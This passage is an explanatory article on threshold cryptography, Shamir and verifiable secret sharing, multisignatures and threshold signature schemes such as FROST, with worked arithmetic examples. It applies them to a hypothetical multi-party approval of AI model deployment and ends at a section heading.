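# Threshold cryptography, multisignatures and key ceremonies as ways to divide authority, including authority over AI systems

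## What does it mean to divide authority with cryptography?

Threshold cryptography divides control of a secret key among several parties, so that an operation such as signing a document or decrypting a file succeeds only when enough of them take part. Multisignatures and key ceremonies also divide authority. In a multisignature, each party signs with its own key, and the approval counts only when enough parties have signed. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using an important key. The organisations that run the internet's root zone, the top level of its naming system, hold such ceremonies, and many companies that store cryptocurrency rely on multisignatures. More recently, researchers have proposed similar controls over powerful AI systems and the chips they run on.

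These arrangements usually follow an m-of-n rule, which requires at least m of n named key holders to act together. The number m is the threshold, and any group of at least m key holders is a quorum. For example, a company that lets any three of its seven directors approve a large payment has a 3-of-7 rule. If the rule exists only in the company's bylaws, a dishonest clerk can still send the money, but a payment system that requires three valid digital signatures would reject the clerk's instruction.

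### Keys, hashes and signatures

A cryptographic key is, in practice, a long random number that an algorithm takes as one of its inputs. Anyone who knows the number can carry out, reverse or check the algorithm's operation, and no one else can. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the cryptographic standards that American federal agencies follow. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of its guidance, compares a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection once an adversary knows the combination. An organisation can own a key, but people use it on its behalf, so particular officials control a ministry's key.

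Encryption turns readable data into data that looks random. In symmetric encryption, the older kind, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Public-key encryption uses two mathematically linked keys. The owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data. Only the private key, which the owner keeps secret, can decrypt that data.

A digital signature also uses a key pair, but the private key is used first. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the usual steps. The signer's software runs the message through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short digest. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, whether the input is a one-line note or the many gigabytes of numbers that make up an AI model. Changing one character of the input changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.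 The signing algorithm then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, a short string of bits.

A verifier needs the message, the signature and the signer's public key. The verifier's software recomputes the digest and runs a calculation that returns yes or no. A yes means that someone able to use the private key signed this message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the right person used the key or that this person had read the message. It also does not show whose key it was, so the verifier has to learn that from another source, typically a list drawn up beforehand. Under an m-of-n rule, that list determines who may approve, and whoever can edit it can change the rule.

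All of this assumes that the private key stays both secret and available. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) points out that a single party with access to a key is a point of failure for confidentiality, integrity and availability, because that party can leak, misuse or lose the key. Backup copies guard against loss, but each copy can also be stolen. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from this dilemma.

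### Two people, two keys

Armed forces and banks also divide authority by physical means, and their methods are a good guide to what an m-of-n rule can do. The best-known example is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The version in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Both must have passed a reliability screening, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Without that knowledge, a second person would meet the numerical requirement but add no protection.

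That rule is procedural and works because people follow it. The launch system for Minuteman missiles builds a similar division into the equipment. Each launch control centre has a crew of two, who must turn their keys at the same moment. In the centre that the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes, the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A successful key turn sends one "launch vote", and a launch takes two votes. *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's Air Force account of the present system, says that the votes must come from two separate crews, so one crew cannot launch alone, and that several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

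The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) restates that the President is the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons. The crews share only the execution of the President's decision. An m-of-n rule can divide either the decision or its execution. Some quorums judge whether an action should happen, while others only confirm that a legitimate order for it has arrived. Members need very different information and independence for the two tasks.

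A safe deposit box follows a 2-of-2 rule between parties with different interests, since opening one typically takes both the customer's key and the bank's (Bank of Hawaii). Minnesota's banking rules keep the two keys separate (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2014). Only authorised staff should have the bank's guard key, they must keep it where customers cannot use it, and the bank may never retain a customer's key. If it did, the bank could open the box alone, even though the box would still have two locks. Cryptographic arrangements can fail in the same way when one party ends up with several keys that look independent.

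### What cryptography adds to a rule

Software can enforce a two-person rule without advanced mathematics. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards for information systems, includes "dual authorization", which reduces the risk from insiders by requiring two authorised people to approve a sensitive command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. A simple version could record two clicks on an "approve" button in a database, but the database's administrator could add the second click. If the approvals are digital signatures, the administrator lacks the private key needed to forge the missing one. Other people can also check the signatures afterwards, from anywhere, without trusting the administrator's records.

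Cryptography also makes it practical to enforce rules that would be unwieldy with physical locks. Shamir begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, the smallest solution takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, one for each group that excludes them. Every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, or those five could get in. Two different groups cannot share that lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open everything. Shamir's method replaces the locks with arithmetic and gives each scientist one share, no longer than the secret.

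The mathematics cannot supply the enforcement point, which is the device or program that acts only after checking the required approvals. Suppose that a server may load an AI model only with three signatures. If its software checks them every time, a lone operator cannot start the model there. If the operator can install software that skips the check, or copy the model to another machine, the signatures still record who approved, but they no longer stop the operator from running the model alone. NIST similarly warns that a product that conforms to its signature standard does not guarantee the security of the system around it.

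A properly encrypted file is useless on any machine without its key, so encryption protects it without relying on a program to check approvals. That protection lasts only until the first decryption, because anyone who keeps a readable copy no longer needs the key holders.

### Five custodians and four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, five custodians share control over the deployment of a powerful AI model: the developer that trained it, the cloud operator whose data centres will run it, an outside evaluator that tests it for dangerous abilities, a regulator, and the regulator's counterpart in another country. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of them must approve before the model goes into use. The message they approve might contain the digest of the model's files, the data centres where the model may run and the date the approval expires.

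People often confuse four ways of giving the custodians this power.

The custodians could divide a secret. Someone creates one private key and splits it into five shares, any three of which can recover it. Under NIST's definition, two shares give no information about the key except possibly its length. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The machine holds no secret between cheques, so the company does not need to protect it from inspection. But it holds the whole key while signing, so someone who has tampered with it could keep a copy.

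In the simplest form of multisignature, separate signatures, each custodian has their own key pair and there is no common key. The enforcement point has a list of the five public keys and accepts a message that has valid signatures from at least three different keys on the list. Its software must implement this 3-of-5 rule and count the signatures correctly.

A threshold signature looks like an ordinary signature from one signer and has a single public key, but three custodians produce it together by using their shares in a joint computation. Brandão and Peralta describe the defining feature as distributing the usual algorithm's computation without bringing the private key together in one place. The custodians can even create the key jointly, through distributed key generation, so that nobody ever holds all of it. Threshold signatures are the hardest of the four to build, and formal guidance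 in the United States is still at an early stage. NIST called for public submissions of such schemes in January 2026 and scheduled 24 preview talks on proposed submissions for September 30 to October 13.

Finally, one device can hold the entire key and require several access cards before using it, which divides permission to use the key without splitting the key itself. Hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes for storing keys, often work this way. The payment-card industry calls this dual control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* entry defines it as two or more people acting in concert, with no single person permitted to access or use the key.

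All four arrangements can implement "three of five must approve", but they give an attacker different targets. To forge an approval, an attacker would target the machine that rebuilds the key in the first arrangement and the device in the last. With separate signatures or a threshold signature, the attacker has to compromise three custodians or find a weakness in the software they share, in how their keys were set up, or at the enforcement point.

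### Three goals in conflict

Whichever arrangement the custodians choose, they want it to prevent any small group of them from acting alone, to work when some of them are missing, and to let them act in time. These three goals are hard to meet together.

The choice of threshold trades the first two off against each other. Under the 3-of-5 rule, two custodians who collude cannot act alone, and two can be bankrupt, ill or unreachable without stopping the other three. With a threshold of four, four custodians would have to collude, but two absences would block any action. Requiring all five would give each custodian a veto, which Shamir warned can paralyse a group. He preferred numbers that let a sufficiently large majority act and a sufficiently large minority block it. A refusal and a lost key have the same effect on the count, so a design that lets fewer objectors block an action also lets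 fewer lost keys block it.

The nuclear services call a severe form of this problem the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate otherwise. The Minuteman voting system is an attempt to meet both requirements, since it takes two crews to launch and more than one to hold back a launch.

Time is a separate constraint, because a quorum may take days to assemble. In its guidance on dual authorization, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. If the five custodians are slow to approve a new model, it reaches users late and the developer loses some revenue. But if withdrawing a model that is already doing harm needs the same three-of-five approval, every hour spent reaching a regulator or a foreign counterpart prolongs the damage, so the rule may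 be unsuitable for withdrawals even if it works well for releases.

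## How can a secret be divided so that only a quorum can recover it?

The five custodians could divide a secret key under their 3-of-5 rule with Shamir's scheme, which uses school algebra. Two points fix a straight line and three fix a parabola. In general, m points fix a polynomial of degree m−1, a sum of terms in powers of x up to m−1. With one point fewer, many such curves fit.

Someone who knows the secret, called the dealer, chooses a polynomial of degree m−1 with the secret as its constant term and random numbers as its other coefficients. At x = 0 every other term vanishes, so the polynomial's value there is the secret. The dealer gives the first holder the value at x = 1, the second the value at x = 2, and so on, then destroys the polynomial. Any m holders have enough points to reconstruct the polynomial and find its value at x = 0.

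The dealer does all this arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders. With ordinary whole numbers, the size of a share would give hints about the secret, but remainders wrap around, which removes those hints.

### A 3-of-5 example

Let the secret be 7 and the prime 17. A 3-of-5 rule needs a polynomial of degree two, and the dealer's random choices give f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². Each share is the remainder when f(x) is divided by 17. For x = 1 to 5, the values of f(x) are 15, 33, 61, 99 and 147, so the shares are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

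Holders 1, 3 and 5 now want the secret back. They do not need to work out the whole polynomial, because a formula known as Lagrange interpolation gives its value at zero directly. Each holder's share gets multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on who is taking part. For holder i, the coefficient is the product of j/(j−i) over the other participants j. For holder 1 that is 3/2 × 5/4, or 15/8. Dividing by 8 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 15, since 8 × 15 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. So the coefficient is 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4. The same steps give 3 for holder 3 and 11 for holder 5. The sum is

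4 × 15 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 211,

and 211 leaves a remainder of 7. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would use the coefficients 3, 14 and 1 and also arrive at 7, so the recovered secret carries no trace of who supplied the shares.

Without a third holder, holders 1 and 3 can fill in only part of the sum. Their two terms add up to 90, which leaves 5 after division by 17, so they know the secret is 5 + 11y, where y is holder 5's share. But y could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different one of the 17 possible secrets. For example, 0 gives 5, 1 gives 16 and 11 gives 7. No secret is more likely than before, because for each one exactly one of the 289 pairs of random coefficients fits the two known shares, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any pair.

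This argument makes no assumption about computing power, so a faster computer would not help the two holders. They can still guess the secret, and in the example a guess succeeds one time in 17. For a 256-bit key, however, the number of possibilities is within a few powers of ten of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

George Blakley published a geometric scheme in the same year. TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions* describes the secret as the first coordinate of a point, with each holder receiving the equation of a flat surface through that point. For a threshold of three, the surfaces are planes in ordinary space. Three planes meet at the point, but two meet in a line, along which the first coordinate can take any value. Shamir called Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient than his own, and later work has mostly built on polynomials.

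In both schemes, recovery depends on the number of shares combined, regardless of how many people hold them. Shamir used this to give some people more weight. Under a threshold of three, a company's president could hold three shares and sign alone, while each vice-president held two and each executive one.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

Suppose holder 3 dishonestly submits 11 instead of the true share, 10. The sum rises by 3, and the group recovers 10 instead of 7, with no sign of an error. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* that a single incorrect share can be enough to produce an incorrect secret. Holder 3 knows the result is too high by exactly 3 and can subtract 3 to get the real secret, while the other two have only the wrong number.

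If all five holders take part, they can try every group of three. The four groups without holder 3 will all get 7, and the other six will get six different wrong answers. This works less well as the number of cheats and holders grows. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, observed that if cheats make up a fixed fraction of a large group, a random quorum almost always includes at least one.

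The dealer could sign each share to stop holder 3, or anyone else, from substituting another, but a dishonest dealer can sign bad shares too. If the dealer gives holder 5 a share of 12 instead of 11, holders 1, 2 and 3 still recover 7, but holders 1, 3 and 5 recover 1. Holder 5 cannot detect the error, because a share on its own looks like any other number. The holders may discover the fault only years later, when they need the key and the dealer is gone.

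### Verifiable secret sharing

Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check a share on receipt. In Feldman's version, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial, which is a number that fixes the coefficient without openly stating it. The usual commitment takes a public number g and raises it to the power of the coefficient, modulo a second, larger prime p. Writing C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on for the commitments, holder i, whose share is sᵢ, checks that

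g^(sᵢ) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²) × … (mod p).

The check works because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents. The right-hand side therefore equals g raised to the value of the dealer's polynomial at i, which anyone can compute without seeing the coefficients.

The example needs a g whose powers repeat every 17 steps, and 8 modulo 103 has this property. The dealer commits to the coefficients 7, 3 and 5 by publishing 8⁷, 8³ and 8⁵ modulo 103, which are 72, 100 and 14. Holder 3, whose share is 10, computes 8¹⁰ and gets 93. Combining the published values as 72 × 100³ × 14⁹ also gives 93, so the share is good. A share of 11 would have given 23 and failed. At recovery, everyone can check everyone else's share the same way, so holder 3's trick no longer works.

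All the holders must see the same commitments, or a dealer could give each of them a different set that fits a bad share. In *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, Chen and Lindell (2024) have the holders send each other what they received and stop if anything differs. Their version protects honest holders even when most of the group is corrupt, but corrupt members can make the procedure fail.

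Feldman's commitments reveal some information about the secret. In the example, anyone can list the 17 powers of 8 and see that 72 is the seventh. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent on an ordinary computer; this is the discrete logarithm problem. Even then, C₀ depends only on the secret, so an attacker can test guesses against it and could find a short password this way. Chen and Lindell argue that the leak is harmless, and even useful, when the secret is the private key of a common type of signature scheme. In that case C₀ is the public key, which the owner would publish anyway, and the holders can use it to confirm that they have shares of the right key.

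Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1992) removed the leak by adding a second random polynomial. Each holder receives a point on both polynomials. Each commitment is g raised to a coefficient of the secret polynomial, multiplied by a second number h raised to the matching coefficient of the random polynomial. For every possible secret, exactly one random value would have produced the same C₀, so the commitments reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power an attacker has. The shares double in size, and the scheme requires that nobody know which power of g equals h, because a dealer who knew it could hand out inconsistent shares that pass the check.

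Feldman's scheme therefore loses its secrecy if someone learns to compute discrete logarithms, while Pedersen's loses its guarantee that the shares are consistent. Pedersen's seems the better choice for a secret that must last decades. An attacker who records the commitments today and can compute discrete logarithms in twenty years will learn nothing about the secret from them, and by then it will be too late to corrupt the original dealing.

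No scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can offer both guarantees against unlimited computing power. Pedersen argues this by supposing that even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not produce inconsistent shares. Every share for holder 3 that passes the public check must then lead to the same secret. Holders 1 and 2, given enough computing power, could search for any such share, combine it with their own two and recover the secret without holder 3.

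Neither version shows that the secret is the one the dealer promised. A developer asked to deposit the key to a model could deal consistent shares of a worthless number, unless the holders have something to compare it with, such as a public key. The holders also cannot tell from the check whether the dealer kept a copy. Pedersen showed that a group can do without a dealer if each member contributes a secret and these are added together, an early form of distributed key generation.

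### Changing the shares while keeping the secret

If a secret lasts for years, a thief has years to collect its shares. When three shares make a quorum, someone who copies one in spring, another in autumn and a third the following year can recover the secret, even though only one holder was compromised at a time. In *Proactive Secret Sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) proposed replacing the shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. In their example, a secret lasts five years and the holders refresh the shares weekly, so a thief has one week instead of five years to steal a quorum of shares.

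To refresh the shares, each holder picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and privately sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's point. Everyone adds the values they receive to their old share. Because the polynomials are all zero at x = 0, the secret stays the same, while every other point changes unpredictably. If the five polynomials in the example add up to 4x + x², the shares change as follows, again modulo 17.

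| Holder | Old share | Change | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Holders 1, 3 and 5 still recover 7, because 4 × 3 + 3 × 14 + 11 × 5 = 109, which leaves 7. A thief who stole holder 1's share before the refresh and the shares of holders 3 and 5 after it would compute 60 + 42 + 55 = 157, which leaves 4, not 7.

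Refreshing works only if the holders erase their old shares. If holders 3 and 5 still have 10 and 11 on a forgotten backup disk, the thief can combine them with the stolen 15 and recover 7, because the old polynomial still encodes the secret. The holders must also erase the changes, because anyone who has holder 1's old share and learns that the change was 5 can work out the new share. Outsiders cannot verify that someone has deleted every copy of a number, so refreshing protects against thieves more reliably than against the holders.

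A dishonest holder could alter the secret during a refresh by sending changes from a polynomial whose constant term is not zero. Herzberg and colleagues detect this with Feldman's check, omitting the commitment to the constant term so that only zero passes. Their protocol also lets the other holders rebuild a lost share for its owner without learning it. It assumes an attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any period, and a holder compromised during a refresh counts towards that limit in the periods both before and after it.

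A group can also use refreshing to remove a member. The remaining members refresh their shares without the departing member, whose old share then can't be combined with the new ones. Former members remain a risk if enough of them kept shares from the same period. Three people who have left a 3-of-5 group, for example, could use such shares to recover the key. Shamir wrote that a share is deleted only when the leaving executive makes it inaccessible "even to himself".

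Refreshing shares regularly requires their holders to be reachable, but a share is safest from hackers on a card in a vault. Chen and Lindell see a practical obstacle in that some holders are people using their own devices who are rarely online together, so they offer a version of refreshing in which each person connects only once. Brandão and Peralta ask every team that submits a threshold scheme to NIST to discuss how the scheme would cope with an attacker who collects shares over time, though the team need not provide a working remedy. NIST's call also covers building blocks such as verifiable secret sharing, for which Baghery (2026) announced a preview submission called PiVer.

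### What secret sharing is good for

None of these remedies protects the secret once it is recovered. A person or machine has to gather three shares and compute the secret from them, and from then on holds the whole secret alone. Verifying the shares only ensures that the recovered secret is correct, and refreshing them afterwards doesn't help because the secret stays the same. Brandão and colleagues therefore recommend secret sharing for data at rest, when nobody needs to use the secret.

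Backups fit that description well. A company that splits a recovery key can tolerate losing a share or two to fire, forgetfulness or theft, and if all goes well, nobody ever needs to assemble the key.

The sealed weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a similar case, but the custodians should not divide the weights themselves. Each of Shamir's shares is as long as the secret, so dividing a one-terabyte file among five custodians would take five terabytes. Refreshing the shares would be worse, since every custodian would have to send new data to every other. *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data*, which looked for more efficient ways to renew shares, described the existing protocols as unsuitable for large volumes of data. It is far easier to encrypt the file once and divide its key, which is usually 256 bits, though the file's secrecy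 then depends on the encryption as well as the shares.

Escrow, in which someone deposits a secret with trustees for release under agreed conditions, also needs only one recovery. A developer might deposit the key to its model so that a regulator could examine the weights after a serious accident or a bankruptcy. Alon, Galil and Yung (1995), in *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary*, write that trustees need verifiable sharing to assure them that they can open the secret later and that no small group of them can open it early. Once the agreed event has happened, the regulator ends up holding the key, which may be what everyone intended.

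Repeated authorization is different because the key must stay secret after each use. If the custodians recover a signing key to approve the release of one model, a copy of the key could survive, which is the same risk the company runs with Shamir's cheque-signing machine. Anyone with the copy could approve every later model alone, and outsiders could not tell because the signatures would look the same. The custodians therefore have to trust the machine that recovers the key every time they sign.

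The custodians could instead retire the key after one signature and deal shares of a new one, but everyone who checks their signatures would need a new public key each time. Threshold signatures avoid both rebuilding the key and replacing it after each use.

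## How can a group sign without assembling the key?

Group members can each sign with their own key, so there is no common key to assemble. Andresen (2011), in *M-of-N Standard Transactions*, proposed a standard format for doing this in Bitcoin. The owner attaches a short script to the coins, listing n public keys and the number m. Anyone who wants to spend the coins must supply m signatures, and every computer that validates the transaction runs the script and counts them.

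The original format allowed at most three keys, which is enough for an escrow with a 2-of-3 rule. A buyer, a seller and a dispute agent hold one key each. If the sale goes well, the buyer and seller sign together to pay the seller. If they disagree, the agent chooses a side and signs with that party to release the money. Andresen also describes a 2-of-2 rule between a customer's computer and a protection service, which confirms each payment with the customer before signing. He advises customers to demand copies of the service's keys in case it goes out of business. A customer with those copies holds both keys, so the arrangement protects against a hacked computer but no longer divides authority between two parties.

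Safe wallets apply the same idea on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs. The wallet is a program with a list of owners and a threshold, and it has no private key. When someone submits a transaction, the program computes its hash and executes the transaction only if enough current owners have validly signed it. Signatures must be sorted by owner, which makes it easy to detect an owner signing twice. A quorum can change the owners or the threshold, or enable "modules", other programs that can then move funds without any owner's signature. A 3-of-5 wallet with a faulty module is therefore less secure than its threshold suggests.

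Collecting a separate signature from each approver takes up space. Blockchain Commons, which promotes open standards for digital wallets, puts Bitcoin's traditional signatures at 72 bytes each, so 100 approvals from a group of 150 would take 7,200 bytes. A different type of signature can record the same approval in 64 bytes.

### Schnorr signatures and MuSig2

A Schnorr signature uses the same arithmetic as Feldman's commitments. The signer has a private key s and publishes Y = g^s, modulo a prime p. For each message, the signer picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = g^r. Hashing R, Y and the message together gives a number c, the challenge. The signer then computes the response

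z = r + c × s

and publishes R and z as the signature. A verifier recomputes c and checks that g^z = R × Y^c. Anyone who knows s can produce a z that passes, and r hides s from everyone who sees the result.

In the running example, the private key is 7, g is 8 and p is 103, so the public key is 8⁷ mod 103, or 72. The nonce is 14, so R is 8¹⁴ mod 103, or 34. Exponents are reduced modulo 17, so if the challenge is 2, the response is 14 + 2 × 7 = 28, which reduces to 11. The verifier checks that 8¹¹ and 34 × 72² both equal 23 modulo 103. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers modulo a prime, but the algebra is the same.

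The signer must never use a nonce twice. If the signer answers a second challenge of 5 with the same nonce, the response is 15. Subtracting the two responses removes the nonce and leaves 4 = 3 × s, and the only solution modulo 17 is s = 7.

Because the response involves only addition and multiplication by a public number, several signers can add their responses together. *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures* (Nick, Ruffing and Jin, 2022) specifies a way to do this for Bitcoin when each signer has their own key pair. The scheme, MuSig2, first combines the signers' public keys into one. Simply multiplying the keys would be unsafe, because the last person to announce a key could choose one that cancels out the others and then sign alone. MuSig2 therefore raises each key to a power that depends on a hash of the whole list of keys, so nobody can work out in advance which key would cancel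 the others.

Signing takes two rounds. The signers first exchange public versions of their nonces, then each sends a partial response. Adding the responses produces an ordinary 64-byte Schnorr signature under the combined key. An outside party can collect and add the contributions, and it can make the session fail but can't forge a signature.

MuSig2 requires every signer to take part, so it implements an n-of-n rule. The five custodians could get a 3-of-5 rule by registering ten combined keys, one for each possible group of three. This becomes impractical as groups grow. Shamir's eleven scientists would need 462 combined keys, the same as the number of locks on their cabinet.

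### Creating a key that nobody holds

A threshold signature avoids this by giving the holders shares of a single key. In distributed key generation, every holder acts as a dealer for part of the key, picking a random number and dividing it among the group by Feldman's method. Each holder then adds up the values they receive, and the total is their share of the key.

Suppose the five holders pick 2, 9, 4, 15 and 11. These add up to 41, which is 7 modulo 17, so the group's private key is 7 even though nobody has computed it. The published commitments to the five numbers are 64, 76, 79, 66 and 23. Anyone can multiply these modulo 103 to get the public key, 72.

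A holder who sees everyone else's commitments before choosing a number can influence the resulting key. Protocols counter this by making participants fix their contributions before anyone reveals them, or prove that they know the numbers behind their commitments. The protocols also need private channels between every pair of holders and a public channel on which everyone sees the same messages. In a talk for Blockchain Commons, Shannon Appelcline described running the process in a wallet that required copying in each member's data by hand. Appelcline put one item in the wrong place and discovered only at the end that the procedure had failed.

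### FROST

FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold) lets any m holders of such shares produce a Schnorr signature. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published it in 2020, and *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in detail.

A simplified version shows the basic idea. Holders 1, 3 and 5 have the shares 15, 10 and 11, and their interpolation coefficients are 4, 3 and 11. They pick the nonces 3, 5 and 6 and publish 8³, 8⁵ and 8⁶, which are 100, 14 and 9. The product of these is 34, so R is the same as before. If the challenge is again 2, each holder computes their nonce plus 2 × coefficient × share:

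- holder 1: 3 + 2 × 4 × 15 = 123, which leaves 4
- holder 3: 5 + 2 × 3 × 10 = 65, which leaves 14
- holder 5: 6 + 2 × 11 × 11 = 248, which leaves 10

The partial responses add up to 28, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. A single signer with key 7 and nonce 14 would have given the same response, because 14 + 2 × 7 is also 28, but nobody in the group has learned the key or the nonce.

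This version is unsafe if the holders run several signing sessions at once. Holder 1's coefficient times share is 60, which leaves 9. Suppose holder 1 uses nonce 3 for a challenge of 2 in one session and nonce 8 for a challenge of 5 in another. The responses are 4 and 2. Their sum, 6, is the response holder 1 would have given with a nonce of 11 and a challenge of 7. If 7 is the challenge for some third message, holder 1 has helped to sign that message without seeing it. An attacker cannot choose the challenges directly, because they come from a hash function. But a dishonest participant who announces a nonce last can try many nonces and see which challenge each one produces. With enough sessions open at once, finding challenges that add up to the right total becomes feasible.

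FROST prevents this by giving each signer two nonces and tying them together with a binding factor. In the first round, signer i picks the secret nonces dᵢ and eᵢ and publishes Dᵢ = g^(dᵢ) and Eᵢ = g^(eᵢ). A coordinator then sends every signer the message M and the list L of all the published values. In the second round, each signer computes

ρᵢ = H₁(Y, M, L, i), the binding factor

R = the product of Dⱼ × Eⱼ^(ρⱼ) over all participating signers j

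c = H₂(R, Y, M), the challenge

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ × eᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ

where H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, λᵢ is the interpolation coefficient and sᵢ is the share. The coordinator adds up the zᵢ to get z, and R and z form the signature.

Each signer's effective nonce is now dᵢ + ρᵢ × eᵢ, which depends on the message and on everyone's published values. If an attacker changes their own nonce to get a more useful challenge, the honest signers' effective nonces also change unpredictably, so the totals no longer match. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023) states that combining responses from different messages or different sets of published values gives an invalid signature. MuSig2 uses two nonces for the same reason.

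Forging a signature remains infeasible even if the coordinator and m−1 of the key holders are corrupt. But a single signer can stop a session from producing a signature by sending a wrong response or none at all, because every signer in the session must complete it honestly. The coordinator can identify a wrong response by checking it against a public value for that holder's share. In the simplified example, holder 3's public value is 8¹⁰, or 93, and the response of 14 passes because 8¹⁴ and 14 × 93⁶ both equal 34. After a failure, the group can try again without the signer responsible. A protocol called ROAST, which runs on top of FROST, organises the retries so that honest signers eventually finish.

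The nonces need more care than in ordinary signing. Ed25519, a widely used signature of the Schnorr type, normally derives the nonce from the key and the message, so signing the same message twice produces the same signature. If a group's signers derived their nonces this way, a dishonest co-signer could ask them to sign the same message twice and change only their own nonce. The honest signers would then answer two different challenges with the same nonces, which would let the co-signer compute their key shares. FROST therefore requires fresh random nonces, which signers must delete after use. Existing Ed25519 software can verify the resulting signatures without modification.

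Connolly and colleagues also recommend that signers check the message's contents, since otherwise they would sign anything the coordinator sends. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) lists adaptations of the protocol, including one whose signers do not all need to be online at the same time and a three-round scheme that can withstand an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running.

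### BLS, RSA and ECDSA

BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, are the easiest to divide. The signer hashes the message to a number-like object h and publishes h^s, without using a nonce. Each holder sends h^(sᵢ), and anyone can raise each of these to its interpolation coefficient and multiply the results to get h^s. The holders do not need to talk to each other or even know who else is signing. The drawback is that the verifier must compute a function called a pairing, which many existing devices do not support.

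An RSA signature is also a power of the hashed message, so one message from each holder is again enough. But the interpolation coefficients contain fractions such as 15/8, and the holders cannot divide in the exponent because exponents wrap around at a number that must stay secret. Victor Shoup solved this in 2000 by multiplying every coefficient by the factorial of the number of holders to make it a whole number. For five holders the factorial is 120, so 15/8 becomes 225. Whoever combines the responses then uses the public key to remove the extra factor. Shoup's scheme relies on a dealer to create the key. A group can generate an RSA key jointly, but the process is slow and complicated.

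ECDSA, the signature that Bitcoin originally used and that ordinary Ethereum accounts still use, is much harder. Its formula is

z = (h + r × s) / k

where h is the hashed message, k is the secret nonce, s is the private key and r is a public number that depends on k. The group must divide by one shared secret and multiply by another. Holders can add shared secrets without any communication, since each just adds their own shares, but multiplying them takes a further protocol. Many designs use Paillier encryption, which allows calculations on numbers while they remain encrypted. Each holder also has to prove that the encrypted numbers they send lie in the right range and that their encryption key has the right form.

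| Scheme | Rounds to sign | Key setup | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr (FROST) | Two, the first possible in advance | Dealer or distributed | Nonces that signers must use only once |
| BLS | One | Dealer or distributed | Verifiers that support pairings |
| RSA (Shoup) | One | Dealer | Creating the key without a dealer |
| ECDSA | Three or four in recent designs, about nine in 2018 | Distributed, with extra keys and proofs | Multiplying shared secrets |

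Cryptocurrency companies used threshold ECDSA despite its difficulty because the blockchains they served verified only ECDSA signatures. In August 2023 two security teams disclosed serious flaws in implementations of it. One team was from Fireblocks, a company that makes custody software, which called the group of flaws it had found BitForge. Some libraries did not check that another participant's Paillier key was the product of two large primes. Others, which implemented a two-party protocol by Yehuda Lindell, continued after a signature had failed to verify, although the protocol's security depends on stopping at that point.

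The security firm Verichains disclosed TSSHOCK in the same month. It concerned a proof that certain auxiliary numbers, which each participant supplies during setup, have the right form. Some libraries accepted false proofs because they prepared the proof's inputs ambiguously, so that different inputs looked the same, or because they ran the proof fewer times than its security required.

In both cases a single corrupt holder could obtain the entire private key. Raising the threshold from three to four would not have helped the custodians, because the attack did not involve collecting shares. Using different libraries might have helped, but threshold ECDSA implementations seldom work with each other, so all the holders in a group usually run the same code.

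### NIST's call and quantum computers

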